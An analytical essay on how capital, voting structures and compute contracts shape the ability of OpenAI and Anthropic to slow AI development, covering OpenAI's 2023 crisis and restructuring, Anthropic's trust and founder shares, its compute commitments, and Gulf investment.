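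By November 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, more than 400 times Open Philanthropy's grant, but it had no seat on the board and no say in Altman's dismissal on 17 November. OpenAI's directors had no legal duty to increase profits for shareholders, and they could remove the chief executive whenever they lost confidence in him.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to resign and join Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's compute and held a licence to its technology, so it could have continued much of the work with the same people. Many employees also owned shares and were about to sell some in a deal that valued the company at more than $80 billion. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Altman returned after five days of pressure from Microsoft, venture investors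 and the staff, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

The staff had motives besides money. Many admired Altman, and the board barely explained why it had dismissed him. But capital had given them shares to protect and an offer from a company able to hire them all at once. If OpenAI had still been a non-profit with 50 researchers and a rented cluster, some might have quit in protest, but they would have had no shares and probably no such offer.

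### OpenAI's new structure

In 2025 OpenAI's investors used contract rights to push for a change in its structure. SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had first planned to take control away from its non-profit, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states.

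The OpenAI restructuring that the attorneys general accepted in October 2025 gave investors ordinary shares and removed the 2019 limit on their returns. Microsoft received about 27 per cent of the company. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent and still appoints the company's directors. Its safety committee can stop a release. But nearly the same people sit on both boards, so the Foundation is a weak check on the company unless its directors are willing to reverse decisions they made as company directors.

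Musk had sued to stop the conversion. In May 2026 a jury found that he had brought his claims too late, so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed the purpose of its donors' gifts. The attorneys general are now the main outsiders who can enforce the 2025 terms. If OpenAI's structure gets in the way of a stock-market listing, a critic quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the agreement.

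OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*. On 12 September, the day of Amodei's first essay on pacing, Altman told an interviewer that listing that year would be "ill-advised" because of growing concern about AI safety. A private company does not have to report to public shareholders every quarter, so waiting gives OpenAI more room to hold back a model. It may also delay the conditional part of Amazon's investment. But the decision changed less than it seemed to, because OpenAI's finance chief had told employees a month earlier that a listing could come as early as 2027, according to IBTimes Australia. OpenAI was also losing about $11 billion a quarter, which gave it other reasons to wait.

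### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic designed its structure partly to avoid OpenAI's problems. During OpenAI's 2023 crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. TIME reports that he told them it could not.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated purpose and the interests of people it affects against shareholders' financial interests. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance. Two other bodies hold most of the formal power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, and what the prospectus calls Founder LLC is a company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders.

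| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Electing and removing most of the board | The trust, through its single Class T share |
| Electing the other directors | Founder LLC, through its single Class F share |
| Other matters put to shareholders generally | Founder LLC |
| Hiring or dismissing the chief executive | The board |
| Strategy and daily management | The board and executives; the trust can only advise |

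The Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, however many shares Anthropic issues. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can direct those votes. If the founders cannot reach a majority, Founder LLC must generally divide its votes in the same proportions as ordinary shareholders. For example, if one founder had left and the other six were split three against three, a 60 to 40 vote by ordinary shareholders would also split the Class F votes 60 to 40, so ordinary shareholders would in effect decide the outcome.

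The founders can give away most of their shares and keep voting control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists founders' holdings that add up to 1.7 billion ordinary shares, including some options. That is roughly a tenth of the company, worth about $141 billion at the listing price. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake, which would leave the seven with about 2 per cent of the company and the same 50.1 per cent of the general vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that they could go further and give away 98 per cent.

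The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the prospectus and finds no founders' share in the first. Anthropic added it later without an expiry date, but it ends if fewer than three founders remain eligible for 90 days in a row. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the company would then wait 450 days and take the share back without paying for it. Ordinary shareholders would choose the directors not chosen by the trust. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

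### When the trust can be overruled

The trust can elect a board majority that would dismiss Amodei, though it cannot dismiss him itself. Whether the trust could survive using that power depends on who can change its rules.

When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it let a supermajority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's lawyers wrote that the required majority would rise as the technology became more powerful. They also called the trust "a kind of modest experiment". Anthropic had not published the details, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the company had never shown that the trustees could do anything the stockholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune was still calling the investors' power to end the trust a kill switch.

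The prospectus seems to have moved the power to overrule the trust from investors to insiders. Mowshowitz reads it as giving that power to the founders and employees together. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no economic value and carry votes only on certain matters. If he is right, Amazon, Google and public shareholders cannot abolish the trust by themselves, so the trust is better protected from investors than before.

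Anthropic's trust is not well protected from the people it might need to restrain. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive and staff defeated a board that had the law on its side. Anthropic's executives and staff could use a vote to try to defeat the trust. Employees might side with the trustees, since many of them joined because of the company's stated commitment to safety. But they also own ordinary shares, so they would lose wealth if the trust stopped a profitable model.

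The trustees' backgrounds matter too. Lichtenberg names four, with a fifth seat empty: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024. Mowshowitz thinks the trust now looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Anthropic might answer that trustees can hire technical advisers, and that knowing when to distrust a chief executive is a different skill from knowing how models work. There is no public case of the trust opposing the executives, so nobody can tell how the trustees or the staff would behave in a dispute.

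### What the compute bill does to a slowdown

Anthropic's compute contracts may limit its choices more than any shareholder does. They total $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. That is 87 per cent of a year's sales at the October 2026 rate of $81 billion, so if revenue fell by 13 per cent, sales would not cover even that year's compute bill.

Anthropic's third-quarter expenses, excluding compute and infrastructure, were about $7.6 billion, or $30.5 billion a year. If those costs stay the same and the $70.7 billion covers all of its compute, the company needs revenue of about $101 billion to break even.

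| Revenue in the year | Amount | The $70.7 billion as a share of revenue | Left for all other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter below the October rate | $61 billion | 116% | −$10 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $68 billion | 104% | −$3 billion |
| October rate | $81 billion | 87% | $10 billion |
| A quarter above the October rate | $101 billion | 70% | $31 billion |
| Twice the October rate | $162 billion | 44% | $91 billion |

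A company growing as fast as Anthropic may well reach the last row, and the contracts make sense only for a company that expects to grow. But Anthropic would find it much harder to cut these commitments than its customers would to cut their spending. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, citing Reuters, reports that for about 80 per cent of an earlier total of $518 billion, Anthropic either cannot cancel or must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Observer reports that 79 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use. Those customers can move most of their work to a rival within weeks.

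Postponing a training run saves little money, since Anthropic has to pay for the chips anyway. It can use them to serve customers or do other research, which is one reason it could afford a six-week delay. A year's delay would be harder to afford if rivals released better models and customers left. Anthropic could rent out its spare chips, as xAI does, but the most likely renters are other AI developers, who would use them to speed up their own work.

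If every lab slowed down together, customers would have no better lab to switch to and Anthropic's revenue would be much safer. The contracts give Anthropic a financial reason to prefer the industry-wide slowdown Amodei proposes over slowing down alone, though that doesn't make his safety argument wrong.

Capital has the opposite effect here, because it lets a lab pay its bills while sales fall. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing at $81 billion, the shortfall in this example would be about $20 billion a year. Its June reserve and the money from the listing, about $236 billion together, would cover that for more than a decade. If revenue halved, the shortfall would be about $61 billion a year, and the money would last almost four years. The listing therefore gave Anthropic some freedom to slow down, which it would lose by spending the proceeds on more long-term contracts.

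*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes a more flexible kind of spending. Anthropic made a $974 million profit in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third after buying $5 billion of compute on short contracts. A lab can let such contracts lapse when it wants to slow down, but the compute may cost more and may not be available when the lab needs it.

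OpenAI is more stretched. Its planned $50 billion of compute for 2026 is about 125 per cent of its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

### Suppliers that own shares

Several of the companies that sell Anthropic compute also invest in it. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Anthropic's commitment was twice the most that the two companies together agreed to invest. Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom also took part in the private placement that accompanied Anthropic's listing.

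Most of Anthropic's strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, hold Class N shares, which have the same economic value as ordinary shares but normally carry no votes. Their influence comes from the business relationship. 24 Chasa reports that Amazon's and Google's clouds accounted for 47 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Google also supplies chips to Anthropic, sells its models, owns part of it and competes with it through Gemini.

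Anthropic has reduced the risk by using many suppliers. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* counts about $637 billion in contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Broadcom and two smaller companies. None of them could easily shut Anthropic down alone, and each would lose a very large customer by trying. SpaceX is the most surprising supplier, because Musk runs a competing lab and has often attacked Anthropic in public. PitchBook (2026) notes a clause that allows termination on 90 days' notice, which is little time to replace a large cluster. So far Musk has apparently preferred to keep the income from the contract.

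In 2023, OpenAI had one main supplier, which also had a licence to its models and was willing to hire its staff. None of Anthropic's suppliers is known to be in that position.

### Gulf money and the next round

In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He had argued publicly that democracies should lead in AI, and Anthropic had reportedly ruled out Saudi money the year before. He estimated that the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest, and wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. He disliked enriching authoritarian rulers, but thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

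Amodei wanted the money without giving the investors any control. He recognised that they might gain some anyway, because a lab that hopes for a large investment in the next round has a reason not to offend whoever might make it. He proposed to find out how much Anthropic could raise without making concessions, and to refuse if investors asked for any.

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's next round, in September 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped lead one in February 2026. No concession to either government has come to light, but this is only weak reassurance, because the influence Amodei described would mostly consist of Anthropic withholding criticism. Its rivals seem to have been less troubled by the question, but they have little claim to be cleaner. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* notes that overlapping groups of sovereign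 wealth funds back Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX.

The memo is some of the best evidence on whether a lab's need for capital changes its conduct. Anthropic dropped a restriction on whose money it would take, and its chief executive said the reason was the cost of staying at the frontier. A lab content to be a year behind the frontier could have refused the money. The listing may reduce any one fund's influence, because Anthropic can now raise money from the public as well.

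### What Anthropic told its early backers

Some of Anthropic's early supporters believed it had agreed not to push AI capabilities forward. The dispute became public after the company released Claude 3 in March 2024 and said the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. The writer Gwern Branwen reported that Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic's first round, had understood from Amodei that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch.

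Nobody has produced a written promise. Anthropic's published statements were looser, and were mostly about being careful with publishing research that makes models more capable. Two honest people can also remember a private conversation differently, especially when one describes a plan and the other hears a commitment.

Anthropic told later investors something quite different. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic planned a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. Anthropic also predicted that companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for others to catch up. Anyone who bought shares on that basis expected Anthropic to advance the frontier if it could.

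Anthropic may have changed its mind about the frontier for reasons unrelated to money, since ChatGPT had already started the race. But the change also suited a company that needed billions of dollars from investors who wanted a leading product. The early backers could do little about it, because the company's earlier assurance, whatever its exact words, does not seem to have been in a contract, unlike the terms of Amazon's and Google's investments.

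### The labs' defence

Anthropic argues that its founders still make the decisions and have made expensive ones. It held back the first Claude in 2022, restricted Claude Mythos, lost its Pentagon work and postponed its next model. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities because of its public purpose, even where this reduces shareholder value in the near term, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports. Investors still paid $83 a share, more than the $70 to $78 Anthropic first proposed. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking for patience.

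This is fairly good evidence that investors have not been giving Anthropic orders. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if restraint became very expensive. The Pentagon contract was small, and the longest delays so far have lasted months. Investors had also made a lot of money by the time of each decision, which makes it easier to be patient.

Anthropic also weakened its safety policy in February 2026, citing its competitors, when it had no public shareholders. Keeping voting control protected the founders from their investors but not from competition with other labs. The compute contracts link the two pressures, because a lab that loses customers to a rival also loses revenue it needs to pay for compute.

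Founder control is common among frontier labs, whatever their attitude to safety. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, Musk holds one at SpaceX, and Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek. This control lets founders ignore shareholders who want more care as well as those who want faster growth. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta for years resisted activists who raised policy concerns at its annual meetings, and that in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle complaints about children's safety. Anthropic's ordinary shareholders could not outvote its founders on such a question either.
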